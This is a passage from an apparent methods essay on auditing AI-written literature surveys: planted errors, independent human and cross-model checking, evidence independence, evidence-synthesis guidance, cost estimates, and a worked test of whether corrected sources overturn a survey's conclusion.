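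Useful errors to plant in a literature survey would include a real identifier with the wrong authors, a nonexistent forum post, a result that omits its condition on model size, and a conclusion broader than the experiment supports. The person who plants them has to keep a list and remove every one afterwards. The answer key also needs checking, since in one part of their test, Kim and colleagues found that 27 references they had labelled as hallucinated were real.

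Two people should check each sampled pair without seeing each other's answers or a model's verdict, which could sway them. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's judgements of AI-written reports with those of human experts. When experts saw the model's reasons for disagreeing with them about whether a passage was relevant, some switched to its answer, more often on questions near their field than on questions from their own research.

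How often raters agree varies with the task. In *Verifiable by Construction*, two people and a language model rated 70 medical claims, each with a quotation attached, and any two of them agreed on 89% to 91% of the claims. Hwang and colleagues found that people and a language model agreed only 69% of the time on whether the cited evidence fully supported a claim, and the model was usually more lenient. The tasks differ in several ways, but judging a claim against one quotation is probably easier than judging it against longer evidence. An auditor can therefore make the job easier by requiring the pipeline to attach a quotation to every important claim.

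Agreement between two people is good but not conclusive evidence that a label is correct. When Liu and colleagues asked an expert to review labels that two annotators had agreed on, the expert confirmed all of them in one part of the dataset and 83% in the other. A third person should settle any pairs the first two disagree on.

A language model can then extend the audit to all 1,000 pairs, and the auditor can use the human sample to correct the model's count. The model should come from a different family than the one that wrote the survey. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* notes that several earlier studies had models assess their own output, which raises concerns about bias. Model families can also differ in how strict they are. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 of 102 claims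 that a human annotator considered supported, while Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient than the other judges. If the auditor uses two models, a person should check the pairs on which they disagree. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because models share many errors.

### Independence of the evidence

By this stage the auditor knows which sources are real and which claims they support, but some sources may report the same evidence. Suppose ten of the survey's works give a figure for how much of the performance gap weak supervision recovers. The auditor lists the experiment, model, dataset and authors behind each figure and finds that three works report the same experiment, so the ten figures come from eight experiments.

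Software can group works by dataset or model, but a person has to read the methods sections to tell whether a work replicates a result or only quotes it. Results that match to the last decimal place are a warning sign of quotation, and they could also reveal a reworded copy of a paper.

The eight experiments may still share a weakness. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would count as only about 2.6 independent experiments. Nobody can work out that correlation from the papers, so the auditor should report what the experiments share. If six of the eight use the same dataset, for example, a flaw in it could undermine most of the evidence.

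### Guidance from evidence synthesis

Medical researchers have the most experience of checking reviews, and their organisations have begun to write rules for AI. Flemyng and 12 colleagues (2025) give the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish systematic reviews. It allows authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of their review. They remain responsible for the result and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, along with its version, purpose and limitations and the evidence that it works.

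*Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, by Thomas and Hair, summarises the RAISE guidance, which recommends evaluating each tool in a chain separately. The guidance distinguishes validation, which tests whether a tool performs well enough for a particular review, from verification, in which a person checks the tool's output. Screening and data extraction need validation, while drafted text and translated search queries need verification. After weighing the evidence, a team can use the tool, use it with extra safeguards or decide against it.

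Much of this would transfer directly to alignment, but Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has no consensus on how well a tool must perform to pass an audit. Cochrane has published the protocol for a study that will compare AI tools with traditional methods across about 15 review updates, which should provide better evidence for medicine. Alignment surveys would need their own tests, especially for forum posts and conceptual arguments.

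### Costs and the choice of auditor

Human judgement accounts for most of the cost. The support check covers about 204 pairs: 150 chosen at random, about 34 central pairs outside that sample, and 20 planted errors. If two people each spend ten minutes on every pair, the check takes 68 hours. It costs about $2,100 at $31 an hour, the average Hwang and colleagues paid their experts. Checking all 1,000 pairs twice would take 333 hours and cost about $10,300.

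The ten-minute figure is an assumption. Hwang and colleagues' figures imply at most about three minutes per claim, but their annotators had the evidence in front of them, whereas an auditor often has to find it in a long paper. People with enough knowledge of alignment may also charge much more than $31.

Reviewing false alarms can cost more than the support check, so a checker that is cheap to run can make an audit more expensive. The manual review for *GhostCite* took about an hour per flag, assuming its 16 checkers worked full time. At that pace, reviewing the roughly 100 flags expected from RefChecker would take about 100 hours, compared with about 11 hours for the 11 flags expected from the two-stage checker.

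An auditor with only two or three days should check the 40 central pairs, trace the ten figures to their experiments, and look for missing negative results. These checks would not give a reliable error rate for the whole survey, but they would cover the errors most likely to overturn its conclusion.

The pipeline's developer can run the automated reference checks, because anyone can repeat them. Someone else should choose the sample, compile the list of known works and judge the central claims. Flemyng and colleagues recommend considering evaluations by independent methodologists with no stake in a tool's performance. For alignment research, the audit team also needs someone who knows the forum literature well. Expertise also affects the verdicts. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts judging whether sources supported claims agreed with the model on 63% of comparisons when the questions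 were near their field, but on 53% when they had written the questions themselves. The researchers suggest that deeper knowledge led the experts to expect more specific support.

Outside auditors need access to the rejected records and the agents' notes, and permission to publish what they find. Otherwise, readers have to take both the survey and the audit on trust.

### Testing whether the conclusion changes

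An error rate of 8% is little help in judging whether the survey's conclusion is right. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* notes that one missing study can change a review's conclusion, although an unbiased sample of the literature may be enough for some questions. The most informative test is therefore to correct the evidence and draw the conclusion again.

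The survey's ten works report that weak supervision recovered 80%, 80%, 80%, 75%, 70%, 65%, 60%, 55%, 45% and 40% of the gap, for an average of 65%. The audit has found three faults:

- The three figures of 80% come from one experiment.
- The source for the 75% figure actually reports 25%.
- The second search found two forum posts, missing from the survey, whose experiments recovered 20% and 10%.

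| Evidence | Average share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Survey as written | 65% |
| Repeated experiment counted once | 61% |
| 75% also corrected to 25% | 55% |
| Two missing posts also added | 47% |

Repairing all three errors brings the average below 50%, so the conclusion fails. On its own, counting the repeated experiment once gives an average of 61%, correcting the wrong figure gives 60%, and adding the posts gives 57%. Any two repairs still leave the average above 50%. An auditor who tested each error separately would have wrongly called all three harmless.

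Correcting a source can also have a different effect from removing it. If the auditor had deleted the misreported result after counting the repeated experiment once, the average would have been 59% instead of 55%. Removal makes sense for a work that doesn't exist, but a real work with a wrong summary should stay in, with its summary corrected.

The test can also show that errors barely affect a study's results. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) used a language model to judge some details in machine-written references. On a sample of 521, the model and a person agreed only 80% of the time, but replacing the model's labels with the person's moved the overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. When the team left out every detail the model had judged, the systems it was comparing ranked in the same order.

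Many conclusions in alignment surveys are arguments, so there is no average to recalculate. The auditor can instead have the pipeline rewrite its conclusion from the corrected sources. Because a language model's output varies between runs, the pipeline should write the conclusion several times from each set of sources, original and corrected. People who don't know which set was used can then judge whether the conclusions differ. For a conceptual argument, they should also check whether each step still has support, because the pipeline might repeat a familiar conclusion whatever its sources contain.

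Some errors will remain after any audit, so it helps to calculate how many it would take to overturn the result. In the survey as written, bringing the average below half would take five missing experiments averaging 15%. After the first two repairs, it would take only two. The capture-recapture estimate suggests that about 30 relevant works turned up in neither search. If one in 12 of those measured the gap, the same share as in the survey, two or three results are still missing, and they could move the corrected average of 47% in either direction.
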